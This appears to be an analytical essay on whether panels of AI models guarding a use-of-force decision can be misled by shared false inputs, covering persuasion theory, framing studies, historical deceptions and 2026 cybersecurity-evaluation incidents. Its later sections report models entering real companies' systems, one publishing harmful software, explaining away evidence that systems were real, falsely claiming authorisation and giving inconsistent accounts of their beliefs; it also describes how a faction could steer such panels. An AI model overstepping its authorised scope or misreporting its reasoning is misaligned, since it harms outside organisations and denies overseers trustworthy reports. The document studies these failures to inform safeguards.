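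A rule that requires less than unanimity gives less protection against a faction. Bardhi and Guo find that a sender who needs only some of the votes, and can coordinate private messages to the voters, can get approval with near certainty. Their argument depends on voters who consider when their own vote would be decisive, which an AI model may never do. Models that judge only their own evidence are still easier to persuade under a majority rule. With three models, a prior of 30% and a threshold of 50%, the faction needs to persuade only two each time and can vary which two. Each model then sees misleading evidence less often than the panel approves because of it, so the faction's highest possible chance of approval rises from 60% to 75%.

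Making the evidence public does not remove the weakness if the voters differ. Alonso and Câmara (2016) show in *Persuading Voters* that under a non-unanimous rule, a politician can design a policy experiment with public results so that different results win over different coalitions. A majority of voters may end up worse off, and under some conditions a majority would prefer a unanimity rule because it forces the politician to supply better evidence.

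Asking each model a different question would help only to the extent that the answers depend on different facts. One model might be asked whether there is an attack, another whether force would be lawful, and a third whether the police could cope alone. If the answers depended on unrelated facts, and each model saw evidence only about its own question, the faction would have to win each approval separately. With the prosecutor's numbers, its limit would fall from 60% to 0.6³, or about 22%. In practice, though, whether there is an armed attack affects all three answers. Bardhi and Guo find that when the voters' concerns are closely enough correlated, the sender again does as well as if it faced only the strictest voter.

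### When the models do not know how the evidence was chosen

The limit p / t protects only receivers who know how the evidence was produced. The model that calculated a 68% chance of attack from one alarm used the right prior and did the arithmetic correctly, but it had no information that someone had picked the alarm out of twenty readings.

Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, studied how far a sender can sway a receiver who wrongly treats several signals as independent. In their example, two states of the world are equally likely. The receiver acts on whichever state seems at least two-thirds likely, and the sender wants the receiver to act on the wrong one. The sender succeeds a third of the time with one signal, half the time with three, and two-thirds of the time with ten. Success becomes almost certain as the number of signals grows.

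The ten signals are each correct 60% of the time, and the receiver knows this. The sender arranges for all ten to be right a third of the time and for exactly four to be right the rest of the time. Each signal is still right 60% of the time overall, so an audit of any single source would find the expected accuracy. A receiver who assumes the signals are independent, and sees four for the truth and six against it, concludes that the wrong answer is about 69% likely. A receiver who knew the design would never be fooled, because a four-to-six split always means that the four are right.

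A faction that wants approval regardless of the facts can use the simpler method of repeating the same evidence. Suppose a weak clue is 1.5 times as likely during an attack as on a quiet evening. If the prior probability of an attack is 30%, the clue raises it to 39%. But if one source sends that clue through ten channels and a model counts each arrival as new evidence, the probability rises to 96%.

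Levy and colleagues describe their result as a worst case. Language models probably fall between their receiver and Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) gave models prosecution and defence evidence and found that their beliefs moved roughly as Bayes's rule requires. But when weak evidence followed strong evidence, conviction rates fell sharply, although the order should not have mattered. Instructing the models to follow Bayes's rule did not remove this order effect. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) also concludes that models are not perfectly rational receivers, and every model it tested was easier to persuade over several exchanges than in one.

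Knowing where evidence comes from helps a model only if it uses that knowledge. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed their beliefs more in response to popular sources, but not more in response to reliable ones. In the same tests, models updated about as much on claims that led them away from the truth as on claims that led them towards it.

### An exercise, a counter-terror operation or the defence of the constitution

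Besides selecting which facts to include, a faction can frame the act by changing how it is described. The order could call the units' entry into the parliament an exercise, a counter-terror operation or the defence of the constitution, although the physical event is the same. Each description could make approval look reasonable, but they can mislead in different ways.

| Problem | Example in the order | Could a better sensor correct it? |
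| --- | --- | --- |
| False fact | "Gunmen are holding the lobby" | Yes, if it covers the lobby and the faction does not control it |
| False fact about an agreement | "The speaker has approved this exercise" | No, but the speaker could |
| Omitted fact | "An alarm is sounding", with nineteen silent sensors left out | Only if its reading reaches the models |
| Contestable legal description | "The members no longer hold office and are occupying the building" | No |

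An independent camera can expose a false claim, but it helps less when the faction omits a fact, because the existing sensors have already recorded the truth. A new sensor that reports through the operations centre gives the faction another reading to withhold and adds another chance of a false alarm.

Omissions can also support a false explanation. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) models a receiver who cannot tell correlation from causation. To persuade this receiver, a sender only has to show that two things occur together and claim that one causes the other. A sophisticated receiver is harder to convince. On the evening in question, a fire alarm in the parliament building might have sent a crowd outside and caused a rise in emergency calls. The faction could report the crowd and the calls, omit the alarm, and write in the order that the crowd is attacking people. A model that was told about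 the alarm could reject that explanation.

A faction can still plausibly describe its actions as constitutional when the models have all the facts. Suppose the parliament has voted to remove the president, and the president's lawyers argue that the vote was void because the rules, read correctly, required more members to be present. Everyone agrees on how many members were there. The dispute is about what the rules require, so perfect footage of the chamber would not resolve it.

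*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses this difficulty using a well-known legal puzzle, whether an ambulance counts as a "vehicle" under a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Someone who asks a language model to settle the question assumes that it has one correct answer and that the model can supply it. Most criticism has focused on the second assumption, but the first may also be wrong. Dietrich and List's ideal observer, who interprets any body of evidence as well as anyone could, could not settle the question if the law does not yet determine an answer.

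Models' answers to such questions can also depend on their phrasing. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked models whether a legal term covered a particular case, using nine phrasings of the same question. GPT-4 gave the same answer to all nine for only five of the test cases, and a large Llama model for only three. Both models are now old. In the parliament example, all three models may receive the same prompt template, so whoever writes it chooses the phrasing for the whole panel.

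That would matter less if models from different developers reacted to wording differently, but at least one large test suggests they react alike. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models from 11 families a choice between two options. Anyone who chose the first would survive, while anyone who chose the second would die unless about half of all people also chose it. One wording stressed the chooser's own survival, and the other stressed that everyone would live if most people chose the second option. The share of answers choosing the second option was 4.3% under the survival wording and 68.8% under the collective one. It rose in every family, though only slightly for DeepSeek. It went from 0% to 71% for Claude models, from 9% to 71% for GPT models, and from 3% to 68% for Grok models. If a model from each of those three families answered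 independently at these rates, all three would choose the second option about 35% of the time under the collective wording and almost never under the survival one.

Wang and Zhang asked for a one-letter answer, which left the models little room to reason, and reasoning seems to make a large difference. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, offered 20 models choices between gambles, described either as gains or as losses. Conversational models were highly sensitive to the description, while reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were not.

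More information helps some models too. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, told six models to answer without reasoning. The models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the same outcomes were described as losses instead of gains. GPT-4.1's gap shrank from 62 points to 4 after it read four cards of background, but GPT-4o-mini's grew from 60 to 66. Most of the cards favoured the safe option, so they may have narrowed some gaps for reasons unrelated to the wording.

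These results suggest that rewording a problem often won't mislead a strong reasoning model if the model can calculate the answer. A false assumption in the question may be more likely to mislead it. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine small and medium-sized models on questions from law, medicine, finance and robotics, keeping the evidence fixed while varying the assumptions built into the question. Models that were accurate on average still gave inconsistent answers about the same fact.

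None of these experiments tested a current reasoning model on a disputed constitutional order. Such an order has no payoff to calculate, and the false or doubtful assumption may be the legal claim. Designers could tell the models to hold the units back whenever an order's legality is seriously disputed. The faction would then gain much less by framing its order as constitutional, but anyone who can start a legal dispute could delay the parliament's defence against a real attack.

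## Have shared false inputs misled people and machines that were meant to check each other?

Shared false information has misled soldiers, intelligence agencies and flight computers, even though all of them had some way to catch errors. People who caught the falsehood in time had found evidence that did not come through the shared source, while those who only doubted what they were shown did less well.

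### False orders in two attempted coups

On 20 July 1944, Claus von Stauffenberg set off a bomb at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia and flew back to Berlin, where he was chief of staff to the commander of the Reserve Army. The conspirators meant to take power through Valkyrie, an existing plan for using the army at home in an emergency. According to the Deutsches Historisches Museum, a teleprinter order would require units to be ready within six hours, form task forces and move to their objectives. Stauffenberg and his brother Berthold had drafted most of the further orders specifying those objectives.

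The first message announced that Hitler was dead and claimed that a clique of party leaders had used the moment to seize power. According to German History in Documents and Images, Stauffenberg believed that the bomb had killed Hitler, who was only slightly injured. The announcement of Hitler's death was therefore an honest mistake, but the claim about party leaders was deliberately false and presented the coup as the suppression of a coup. An officer who obeyed could believe he was defending the state, like the models in the parliament example.

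The plan depended on many commanders, but all their orders came from one headquarters, so an officer who compared his orders with a neighbour's would have found that they matched.

Major Otto Ernst Remer commanded the guard unit in Berlin. The conspirators told him to arrest senior officials, beginning with the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels. TracesOfWar's *Remer, Otto-Ernst* recounts that when Remer arrived, he learned that Hitler was alive, and Goebbels telephoned Hitler's headquarters. Remer spoke to Hitler and then turned his troops against the conspirators.

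One of the conspirators, General Fellgiebel, was in the army signals service, but the army did not control every line. Taylor, writing for Warfare History Network, puts the army's signal troops at 200,000 in June 1944 and the air force's at 400,000. Fellgiebel and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, complained about the duplication, but Hitler kept it because he trusted the air force more than the army. Whichever network carried Goebbels's call, the conspirators had left a line open to Hitler, whom they had declared dead, and then sent Remer to Goebbels, who could use it.

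The details of that evening are less certain than they appear in popular accounts. The historian Heinemann (2020) notes that nobody has yet written a precise history of the day from all the surviving sources, and Remer had an obvious interest in the version he published. Historians do not dispute that he changed sides. Such a check helps whoever holds power, deservedly or not, and in this case the channel that exposed the false order protected a dictator.

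The evidence about Turkey is harder to interpret. On 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow the government. Reporting on the trials supports two stories better than the common account that soldiers left their barracks believing they were on an exercise. According to the Stockholm Center for Freedom, a group critical of the Turkish government, court statements showed that some soldiers thought they were being sent out against a possible terrorist attack. In an Ankara case, the court ruled that pro-coup officers had "tricked" 100 cadets with the rank of lieutenant by saying they would be taken to "a safe zone". The officers instead sent them to army headquarters with guns but no ammunition, Daily Sabah (2018) reported.

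Stockholm Center for Freedom's *100 acquitted, 64 given life sentences in military academy coup trial* reports that the court acquitted 100 of the 164 defendants in that case, gave 60 life sentences and gave four aggravated life sentences, the harshest in Turkish law. The defendants' own statements are weak evidence, since people facing life in prison have a strong motive to plead ignorance. The ruling is stronger evidence because critics accuse Turkish courts of yielding to the government, and a court under that kind of pressure had little reason to invent an excuse for people accused of joining the coup. Daily Sabah, which reported the finding, is a pro-government newspaper.

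Other courts were much less lenient. In January 2020, an Istanbul court sentenced 70 people to life and acquitted two in a case against air force cadets and two conscripts who had driven them to the city (Daily Sabah, *70 sentenced to life over FETÖ's 2016 coup attempt*, 2020). Al-Monitor (2018) called the cadets' life sentences the most lopsided punishment of the coup trials, given what the cadets had done that night, and counted more than 400 of them, aged 19 to 22, in jail. A conviction does not establish what a particular cadet had been told. The record supports the claim that officers deceived some of the soldiers about the purpose of their orders, but it does not support any estimate of how many.

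Terrorist attacks had been frequent in Turkey in the months before, so a sudden deployment against one was believable. As described earlier, a faction gains this advantage by waiting for a bombing or a week of riots. The same officers also gave the cadets both their orders and the explanation for them. Someone outside the chain of command could have corrected the story. A photograph published with Daily Sabah's 2020 report shows civilians confronting soldiers on the Bosporus Bridge that night, but by then the soldiers were already in position.

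### One informant and almost a hundred reports

In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Their joint estimate relied heavily on the claim that Iraq was making them in mobile laboratories. Almost all the evidence for that claim came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. The *Case Study* on Iraq, published in 2005 by the presidential WMD Commission, traces how this happened and is the fullest account of a shared input misleading organisations that were supposed to check it.

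Germany's intelligence service debriefed Curveball and passed the results to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent them to the other agencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA distributed almost 100 of his reports. The Germans would not let the Americans question him, saying he refused to speak to them.

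At each stage, people assumed that someone else had done the checking. The DIA's human intelligence service saw itself as a "conduit" and left it to analysts to decide whether Curveball was credible. The analysts could judge only whether his reports were consistent and technically plausible, and Curveball, as a chemical engineer, could make them so. In the autumn of 2002, a representative of the German service told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but thought it "no big deal", assuming that the agencies had plenty of other evidence. Readers of the estimate could not have known that the claim about the laboratories depended on Curveball, because the estimate attributed it to "multiple sensitive sources".

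Three other people had each provided one report. The first withdrew his story in October 2003. The second was associated with an Iraqi exile group, and the CIA and a foreign service had judged him a fabricator early in 2002. The DIA issued a warning about him that May but did not recall his report, so analysts began using it again two months later. The third described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. The WMD Commission found no sign that the exile group had coached Curveball. If the four stories arose separately, their agreement may show that people who want something from the same hosts can tell those hosts similar things without sharing a source.

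A CIA memo from December 2002 recorded that several countries' intelligence services had met in 2001 and had all judged the core of Curveball's reporting reliable. They were all assessing one man's account. One foreign service told the CIA in April 2002 that parts of his behaviour were typical of fabricators, but it continued to support his reporting officially despite these doubts.

Evidence from a separate source was available well before the war. In 2001, two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the path that Curveball's trailers supposedly used. The analysts dismissed this, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellite surveillance. They knew that Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before 1991, so they interpreted the lack of evidence as further concealment. One CIA memo cited years of fruitless searching by UN inspectors as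 a sign that the laboratories were well hidden.

Investigators discredited Curveball's story only after the invasion, when they could work in Iraq. The people he had named as designers of the laboratories had never heard of him. His former supervisors said that he had been fired in 1995, the year the secret programme supposedly began in their office. He claimed to have been present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers, but his family said he was abroad at the time. By the end of October 2003, the analysts investigating in Iraq thought he had made everything up, but CIA headquarters still supported him. Travel records convinced most of the remaining analysts in January 2004. In March, the CIA finally questioned him in person, and he could not explain the wall.

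The WMD Commission mainly blamed analysts' strong assumptions about Iraq's intentions, which led them to accept a single source they had never met. The analysts therefore shared a prior as well as a source. Separate reporting might have corrected the source's claims, but the wall shows that the prior could also lead analysts to discount such reporting.

### Test data at NORAD

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian air defence headquarters in Colorado, displayed a large Soviet missile attack, but the data came from a test. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes the error to a technician who put a training tape into the wrong computer. GAO, the US government's audit office, wrote more generally in 1981 that test data had been "inadvertently injected" into the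 operational system.

*False Alarm*, a memorandum to President Carter, explained that the system was designed to send such warnings automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. A command post that waited for a telephone call might lose minutes it could not spare. But automatic sending also meant that officers at several posts saw the same false warning, so they could gain nothing by comparing their screens.

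Staff at the warning centre learned the truth by contacting the radar sites, whose radars were not detecting any missiles. The rule of confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor rests on the same idea. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data ran for three minutes, and within eight minutes of its first appearance NORAD was confident that there was no attack.

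Scepticism also played a part. Relations between the superpowers were fairly calm, and the Union of Concerned Scientists notes that some people doubted the warning from the start. But officers who dismiss an alarm because most alarms are false would also dismiss a real one. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote afterwards that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and found the complacency about them disturbing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* documents further false warnings from NORAD's computers in 1980.

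### Frozen sensors on two aircraft

Airbus jets carry three sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. If the angle grows too large, the wings stall, so the flight computers normally stop the pilot from exceeding a limit. On 27 November 2008, the crew of XL Airways Germany flight 888T set out to test this protection because the airline was about to return the leased A320 to Air New Zealand.

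Three days earlier, workers at Perpignan in southern France had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the sensors. Water entered two of the sensors and froze at cruising altitude. Those two stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, according to findings from the BEA, the French air accident investigators, reproduced by the pilot and writer Albright. The monitoring system gave no warning of the fault because both sensors had stuck at nearly the same moment and nearly the same value.

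The crew slowed the aircraft and waited for the computers to intervene, but the protection never activated. The cockpit display shows the lowest safe speeds, but the computers were calculating them from the frozen readings, so the displayed limits fell as the aircraft slowed. A stall warning sounded at 99 knots, and the recordings stopped 62 seconds later. BEA's *Information Sheet I* confirms that all seven people on board died.

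The protection failed because two of the three sensors were frozen, but the third still worked and set off the stall warning. The computers also estimated the aircraft's weight in two ways, from the angle of attack and from its take-off weight and fuel use. When the estimates differed, the computers displayed a message to check the weight, but the crew did not notice it.

Frozen sensors were only part of the cause. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the BEA's final report, the crew had not been trained for such flights and began the check at about 4,000 feet, although Airbus's manual required at least 10,000. The same manual tells pilots to plan for the tested system to malfunction. At that height, the pilots' safety depended on the computers they were meant to check.

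A Lufthansa A321 over Spain is a much clearer example of outvoting. On 5 November 2014, two of its three sensors froze at about 4.5 degrees, when the limit at that speed was 4.2, so the computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. The third sensor was correct. The computers rejected its reading because they were programmed to accept two similar values as correct, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*. The aircraft lost 4,000 feet. A pilot had to hold the stick two-thirds of the way back to fly level, according to *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*.

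The crew sent a message to the airline's maintenance staff, who at first suggested turning off the third air data unit, which was connected to the working sensor. Doing so made no difference, and the crew turned the unit back on. Twelve minutes later, after going through the data, the staff wrote that sensors one and two appeared to be frozen. The crew turned off the second unit, the aircraft stopped pushing its nose down, and they landed safely, according to AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014*.

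Requiring unanimity would prevent this kind of outvoting, but the first advice from the ground suggests that this rule could fail too. If one model receives correct inputs and keeps refusing what the others approve, an operator may decide it is broken and turn it off.

### A separate channel or a more sceptical judge?

The table shows what evidence existed outside the shared source in each case and whether it helped in time.

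| Case | Evidence from outside the shared source | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Berlin, 1944 | A telephone call to Hitler | Remer changed sides within hours |
| Turkey, 2016 | People outside the chain of command | Too late to stop the soldiers from deploying |
| Curveball | Satellite images, then travel records and an interview | Analysts explained away the images, and the rest came after the war |
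| NORAD, 1979 | The radar sites' own readings | NORAD ruled out an attack in eight minutes |
| Flight 888T, 2008 | A third sensor and a separate weight estimate | The stall warning came too late, and the crew missed the message about the weight |
| Lufthansa A321, 2014 | Ground staff reading each sensor's data | The crew regained normal control |

In the cases that ended well, people caught the error mainly through a separate channel of information. Remer had been carrying out the conspirators' orders until he heard from Hitler. At NORAD, scepticism probably made people readier to check, but they could not have known from scepticism alone whether missiles were coming. The ground staff helping the A321 did no better than the computers until they looked at the sensors one by one.

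The Curveball case is the best test of scepticism because the CIA had a good sceptic, an official under the division chief who argued in December 2002 that nobody had properly vetted Curveball. Some of the official's reasons came from a separate channel, such as the German representative's remarks. Others came from Curveball's behaviour, including how his reporting had improved over time, then declined once he had the equivalent of a green card. The official also pointed out that the supposed corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to a certain place, not that anyone made weapons there. These arguments were sound, and a careful AI model might notice similar patterns. But the analyst on the other side knew the reports better, the official had no fact that settled the matter, and the analyst prevailed.

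The analysts who trusted Curveball suspected deception, but they doubted the wrong evidence and concluded that the wall contradicting his account was fake. Instructing a model to watch for deception could lead it to make the same mistake. If the captured feed shows gunmen and an independent camera shows an empty lobby, a suspicious model might decide that the attackers have tampered with the camera.

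A new fact is also less likely to expose a false story that can accommodate it. Analysts could fit a wall into their story because the wall might be temporary, but they found it much harder to explain how a man who was abroad could have witnessed an accident in Iraq. Hitler's voice on the telephone was similarly difficult to reconcile with an order that began by announcing his death. For the parliament, a useful independent source, such as a direct line to the members inside, would therefore provide evidence about the claim that the whole order depends on.

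### What accidents can teach about deliberate deception

The NORAD alarm and the two flights were accidents, so nobody was trying to defeat the checks. NORAD's staff could ask the radar sites because no one had cut the lines or prepared false answers. A faction would try to find out which independent source the models consult and take control of it too, so accidents probably overstate how well separate channels work. The Valkyrie conspirators are a closer comparison because they deliberately tried to cut communications, and they missed a line even though they had recruited a signals general.

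The 1979 alarm also happened to come when tensions were low, a time no faction would have chosen for a false alarm. During a crisis, people might have doubted the same display less, even though the radars would still have shown no attack.

In one respect, deliberate deception is more fragile than a false input from a tape, because a faction depends on accomplices who may talk, and its lies have to fit facts it does not control. Curveball had to place himself in Iraq on particular dates, and he had no influence over the satellites or travel records that could be used to check his story. A faction inside the interior ministry might control several such sources at once. Curveball's case therefore shows how far a lone liar can get when institutions fail to check, but it is little guide to what a well-placed group could do.

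### Deceptions that nobody has found

We know about all these cases because the falsehood came out, so it is hard to generalise from them. Investigators recovered flight 888T's recordings. Curveball's story collapsed after the invasion of Iraq gave American investigators access to his supervisors and family. Without the war, he might still appear in the files as a credible source. Conspirators who take power can also control the archives and courts that would otherwise expose them.

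This effect could be large. Suppose separate channels defeat half of all deceptions, and all the defeated ones become public, but only one in ten of the successful ones does. Historians would know of ten defeated deceptions for every one that worked. They might conclude that separate channels succeed 91% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

Some successful deceptions come to light, since a new government may not care who learns how it took power. The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because investigators write long reports about crashes and about false alarms that reach the president, while a bad reading that someone corrects with a quick phone call may leave no record. The cases can therefore show how shared inputs fail and what has exposed them, but not how often a separate channel would stop a faction.

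## What happened when several developers' models were given the same false premise?

In 2026, AI models from four developers entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests that should have run on closed networks. Models from at least two of the developers had been falsely told that they had no internet access. Nobody meant to deceive the models or asked them to vote, but this is the closest known case of one upstream error reaching separately developed models and ending in harmful actions.

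### One testing company and four developers

AI developers hire Irregular, a security company, to measure how well their unreleased models can attack computer systems. In a typical test, called a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to find information hidden on a made-up company's machine. Some of Irregular's test environments were open to the internet by mistake.

The first public account was Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs in July and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. It later found a fourth incident, from January. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how one of them happened. Irregular had named a fictional target without realising that the name matched a real web domain, and several customers' models mistook the real site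 for part of the exercise.

| Developer | What the models' instructions said about the internet | What the models did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | They were in a simulation without internet access | Four models entered real systems, and one of them stopped after recognising a real company |
| OpenAI | They had no internet access | A model entered a real website, taking it for part of the simulation |
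| Meta | Not disclosed | A model entered another company's service |
| Google | Not disclosed | Gemini entered three companies' systems and reportedly stopped after recognising that they were real |

OpenAI (2026) confirmed in August that its incident had the same cause as Anthropic's. In the same statement, it described a second incident in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, but the institute had deliberately allowed internet access in those tests.

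Less is public about Meta and Google. Pardesi, Sultan and Dey reported for Reuters that Irregular called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, reports that Meta promised a full retrospective, but Meta's statements at the time did not cover the prompt. For Google, Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Irregular confirmed the same security issues and had not intended Gemini to get online. Irregular's descriptions concern the environment and do not establish what the prompts contained. Meta's and Google's models probably received a similar false statement, but Anthropic describes the sentence as part of its own evaluation prompt, so other developers may have used different wording or no such statement.

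Sabin also reports that Gemini stopped as soon as it recognised the companies as real. Kerns (2026) adds in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini reportedly took no information from them, and that Google had not disclosed the incidents earlier because "the model acted appropriately". Neither article draws on a published transcript. Gemini had already gained access before it stopped, and it is unclear how many signs that the companies were real it had passed over by then.

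Anthropic misunderstood what Irregular had set up and wrote the false statement in good faith. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on how the tests would run. Several developers relied on Irregular for a fact that none of them had checked, which put it in the same position as the operations centre in the parliament example.

### Anthropic's first explanation

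In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developer intends. The prompt had ruled out internet access, and such exercises often include realistic details, so the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. On this account, the models were sound but acted on a bad input, as also happens when a shared bad input leads models to false agreement.

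By the end of August, Anthropic had partly changed its mind. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blamed the set-up, but also named two faults in the models. They had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

In the full assessment that followed in September, Anthropic withdrew the July explanation and conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Its researchers had since questioned the models at many points in the transcripts, rerun them from chosen points after editing the evidence they saw, and used tools that try to read a model's internal state.

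These are a developer's findings about its own models. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. It initially lasts eight weeks, and the two can extend it. METR had not yet checked the results when Anthropic published them.

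### How Mythos 5 treated the evidence

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". But it then concluded that the internet it had reached was simulated, partly because it took the year the systems gave, 2026, as a sign of staging.

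Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of it real. During the incident, the model had clearly described incoming evidence as real after only three of its actions, or about 1%. It called the evidence simulated after 72% and did not address whether it was real after the other 27%.

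The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the copies had to answer a direct question and the original model did not. But the original still took a position after nearly three-quarters of its actions, and almost every time it chose the simulation.

The model also became less willing to admit possible harm as it went on. When Anthropic paused the transcript shortly after the model had committed to its plan and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, the model said they might in up to 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 of nearly 1,900 and was close to zero when the model published the software. If the false prompt alone had misled the model, it should have been most confident at the start that it was in a simulation.

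Stronger evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the system was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead with the plan in about 45% of reruns, whether the added evidence pointed to a real system, a fake one or neither.

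A plain statement worked much better. When Anthropic added a line saying that the machine was live on the public internet and not an emulation, the model never published the software by its original route. But in 22% of those reruns, it looked for a simulated place to publish it.

Anthropic also tried reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in its context, in 55% when one turn of the model's own work came after the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did.

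These results suggest that a second camera may not be enough for the parliament. A model that has started to treat the evening as an exercise might note that the lobby looks empty and approve the entry anyway. A direct statement from the speaker that there is no exercise would probably help more, especially if it came just before the decision.

It is harder to tell whether Mythos 5 internally represented the environment as real. Tools for reading its internal state found signs that it did in 44 of the 234 actions where it explicitly called the environment simulated. These tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. The model's answers were also inconsistent. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions and in 27% when told that its operators would not read the answer.

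### Four models with different excuses

The models did not all make the same mistake, although all of them ended up in real systems.

| Model | What it took the real systems for | What stopped it most reliably in reruns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet | A plain statement that the system was real, or a reminder of scope just before it acted |
| Internal research model | Parts of a sealed copy of the internet, then other competitors' targets | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real |
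| Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | A note that access was prohibited |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | Not tested |

Anthropic's unreleased internal research model made the most serious attempt to answer the question. After its assigned target went offline, it tested whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It counted 31% of its findings as evidence of a real system, while a separate copy put the figure at 66%. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model reached the same conclusion three times out of four.

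Later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. In July, Anthropic had found this encouraging and suggested that more advanced models might respond better. But when the researchers reran the model from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It may still have stopped eventually, given many more chances, but the original decision looks partly like luck. The same could be true of Gemini's reported good conduct, which is based on three incidents that nobody has publicly replayed.

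The research model was also poor at predicting its own behavior. In 225 of 300 answers, it said it would not proceed if it knew for certain that the target was real. In 210 of those 225, it then proceeded, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing its plan.

When asked whether its target was a real company, Opus 4.7 correctly answered yes 89% of the time. But 75% of the time it wrongly claimed to have authorisation, because the company shared the fictional target's name and was reachable from the exercise network. Irregular writes that the instructions for this test gave internal addresses for the model's target, while Anthropic writes that its prompts set no limits on where to look. Both could be true, since giving an address does not forbid a model from searching elsewhere.

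More proof that the company was real made no difference to Opus 4.7. It interacted with the company's site in 69% of the unedited reruns, and in 67% after Anthropic added a record showing that the business was years old. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, nearly all of it only reading, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. Better sensors would not have helped, just as they would not help with a false claim that the speaker has agreed to an exercise.

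The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible, and tried eight times to end the run, but a fault in the testing software prevented it. The research model would probably also have quit if it could. When Anthropic gave it a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it always used the command within four turns of losing its target. Models that vote on the use of force should presumably have a working way to answer that they cannot tell, and the software that counts the votes should treat that answer as a refusal.

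In a vote, four models could approve the same order for four incompatible reasons.

### How a panel might have voted

Anthropic also placed other Claude models at the moments when the original ones took harmful steps, and recorded whether these models went ahead on the next turn. This shows how several models respond to the same misleading context, although it wasn't designed as a test of voting. The table shows how often three of the models would all have gone ahead if they had decided independently at these approximate rates.

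| Decision | Opus 4.7 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 commits to publishing the software | 33–47% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| The research model turns to neighbouring systems | about 100% | about 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Opus 4.7 finds the real company | 83% | 52% | 18% | 8% |

A unanimity rule would have helped, since even at the worst of the three decisions, one model would have stopped the others about three-quarters of the time. But averages over many situations would be a poor guide to choosing the panel. Opus 5, for example, always refused at the first decision but almost never at the second, where it did worse than some older models. If the research model had replaced Mythos 5.1 on the panel, all three models would have gone ahead at the second decision almost every time.

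These rates come from a single turn in which each model continued work that another had begun, and all of the models come from one developer. A panel of models from different developers might disagree more often, making unanimous mistakes rarer, but its models may still be less independent than the last column assumes.

The dissenting models had evidence to go on because they could still see signs that the system was real. A faction would try to remove those signs, and one of Anthropic's edits suggests how much that might help. When the researchers changed the real company's identifying details to look fictitious, the research model's rate of stopping fell from 5.5% to zero.

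### A monitor that believed the model

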